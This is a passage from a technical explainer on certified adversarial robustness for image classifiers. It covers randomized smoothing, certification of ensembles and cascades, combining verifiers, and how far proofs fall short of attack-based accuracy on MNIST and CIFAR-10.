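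*Randomized smoothing* works with networks of any size. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019, the system makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The method is similar to an ensemble vote, except that a single network casts all the votes. If the winning label has a probability p of more than one half, no change with an L2 length below

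R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can make another label win. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how much the vote can change.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. Changing every color value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1.5/255 moves the image that far, so this certificate falls far short of covering an L∞ budget of 8/255. A larger σ increases R for a given p, but the added noise makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p.

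The system also has to estimate p from a sample, so it uses a cautious lower estimate and accepts a small chance of error, such as 0.1%. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, that estimate limits R to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this example. The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies. An attacker may still fool the network if it runs once without noise.

### When does an ensemble certify more than one model?

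A unanimity rule is the easiest to certify, because an attacker must make every member give the same wrong label. Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, note that certifying one member is therefore enough. For a majority vote, their simplest method needs certificates for more than half of the members. If the system averages raw scores, the verifier can treat the whole ensemble as one large network.

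A certificate that the average gives the right label everywhere within the budget also proves that the members never unanimously choose a wrong label there. If every member scored the same wrong label above the right one, the average would too.

Jonas and Evans trained ten MNIST networks, each to resist changes to images of one digit. The network for the digit 3 had 84.2% certified accuracy on images of 3s but only 8.5% on the full test set. The table shows the results they could certify by averaging such specialized networks, with an L∞ budget of 0.1.

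| Networks | Certified accuracy | Errors on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One, trained on all digits | 72.7% | 5.0% |
| Two | 78.1% | 3.0% |
| Five | 85.3% | 1.7% |
| Ten | 85.6% | 1.5% |

When all ten networks had to agree, they agreed on a wrong label for only 0.1% of clean images, but the system rejected 9.7% of clean images. With five networks and a majority vote, Jonas and Evans could certify almost nothing, because usually only one specialist was trained to protect any given digit.

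The ensemble's advantage depends on a weak baseline. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a single well-trained network from 2018 with 95.5% certified accuracy on MNIST at the same budget, which is better than the ten specialists achieved.

Mangal and colleagues also give a sound rule for certifying a vote. They assume every member without a certificate could switch to the strongest rival label. The rule certifies the result only if the winner's certified votes outnumber the rival's certified votes and all the uncertified votes combined.

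Suppose three equally weighted networks each certify the right label on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two networks certify each of 75 images, the ensemble certifies all 75, because two votes outnumber the third. If all three networks certify the same 50 images, the ensemble certifies only those 50. The networks have to differ enough to cover more images but overlap enough for two of them to certify each one. Mangal and colleagues found this balance difficult to achieve on realistic data.

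Averaging can also help when the members' weaknesses partly cancel out. Suppose the lower bounds on two networks' margins change with two pixels at rates of (2, 1) and (2, −1). If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, each bound can fall by 3ε. The average has rates of (2, 0), so it can fall by only 2ε. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) looks for weights that produce this cancellation and notes that equal weights on a few models don't guarantee it.

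### Combining proofs safely

If several sound verifiers check the same network, one proof is enough. The others may fail because their bounds are too loose, but that doesn't weaken the proof. Maleki and Adibi's framework therefore saves time by trying linear programming first and running semidefinite programming only on the images that remain.

On an MNIST network trained with the linear method, the linear verifier certified 82% of images at a budget of 0.1. Combining it with semidefinite programming certified 88%, the same as semidefinite programming alone, and cut the average time from 329 minutes per image to 59. PGD fooled the network on the other 12%, so the network's robust accuracy on these images was exactly 88%.

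Combining verifiers can also increase the number of certified images. In another test, the linear method certified 14% of images and the semidefinite method 22%, but together they certified 36%. In theory the semidefinite method, which is tighter, should have certified every image the linear method did, but its solver often failed to reach a solution.

Combining certified *networks* in the same way is unsafe. Earlier researchers had proposed a cascade that tries several networks in order and returns the first certified answer. Mangal and colleagues proved that the cascade's answer can change within the budget even if every individual certificate is correct.

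Suppose network A can't certify its answer for a picture of a 4, so the system moves on to network B, which certifies "4". An attacker changes the picture slightly, and network A now certifies "9". The system returns "9" without running B. B's certificate was correct, since B would still answer "4", but it doesn't guarantee that the system will still use B's answer.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that searches for such switches. One MNIST cascade had a reported certified accuracy of 96.3% at a budget of 0.1. The attack found a harmful input for 88.7% of the supposedly certified images, and the cascade's accuracy fell to 11.2%. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a cascade with a reported certified accuracy of 28.3% at a budget of 8/255 still had 23.8% accuracy under attack.

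The agreement checks in earlier sections are not sound in this sense. Each accepts some harmful inputs, so even unanimous acceptance isn't a proof.

### Proofs still cover far less than tests suggest

Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy under the best known attacks. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10 with L∞ budgets. The certified figures and the first attack figure come from Tramèr's comparison, and the second attack figure comes from RobustBench.

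| Budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% (2020) | 79% (2021) |
| 8/255 | 33% (2020) | 73.7% (April 2026) |

The first row is the fairer comparison, because the two results are only a year apart. Certified training has probably improved since 2020, so the second row may exaggerate today's gap. The certified and attacked networks are different, so the gap doesn't mean that half of the apparently robust images are vulnerable. Training for certification often greatly reduces accuracy on clean images. In Mangal and colleagues' tests, the best certified network for 8/255, which dates from 2018, classified only 27.6% of clean images correctly.

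Network size is another limit. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, on MNIST networks with a perturbation budget of 0.05. The verifier ran out of time on 1.6% of images for a network with about 510 units, and on 27.5% for one with about 1,540. By comparison, the usual CIFAR-10 version of a ResNet-18 has more than 550,000 units. Approximate methods and randomized smoothing can handle larger networks, but they may leave many safe images uncertified.

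A proof also depends on whether the budget allows the right changes. Afzal and colleagues manually checked 695 altered digits that the verifier had reported as errors for one network. In 79 of them, or 11%, the network's new label was reasonable, for example because a 0 had come to look like a 6. For a CIFAR-10 network, the new label was reasonable in 35 of 615 images. A verifier that requires the label to stay the same will not certify such images.

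Other harmful changes fall outside the budget. For example, an L∞ certificate doesn't cover an attacker who slightly shifts the positions of pixels. Text attacks have no natural budget for a certificate to cover.
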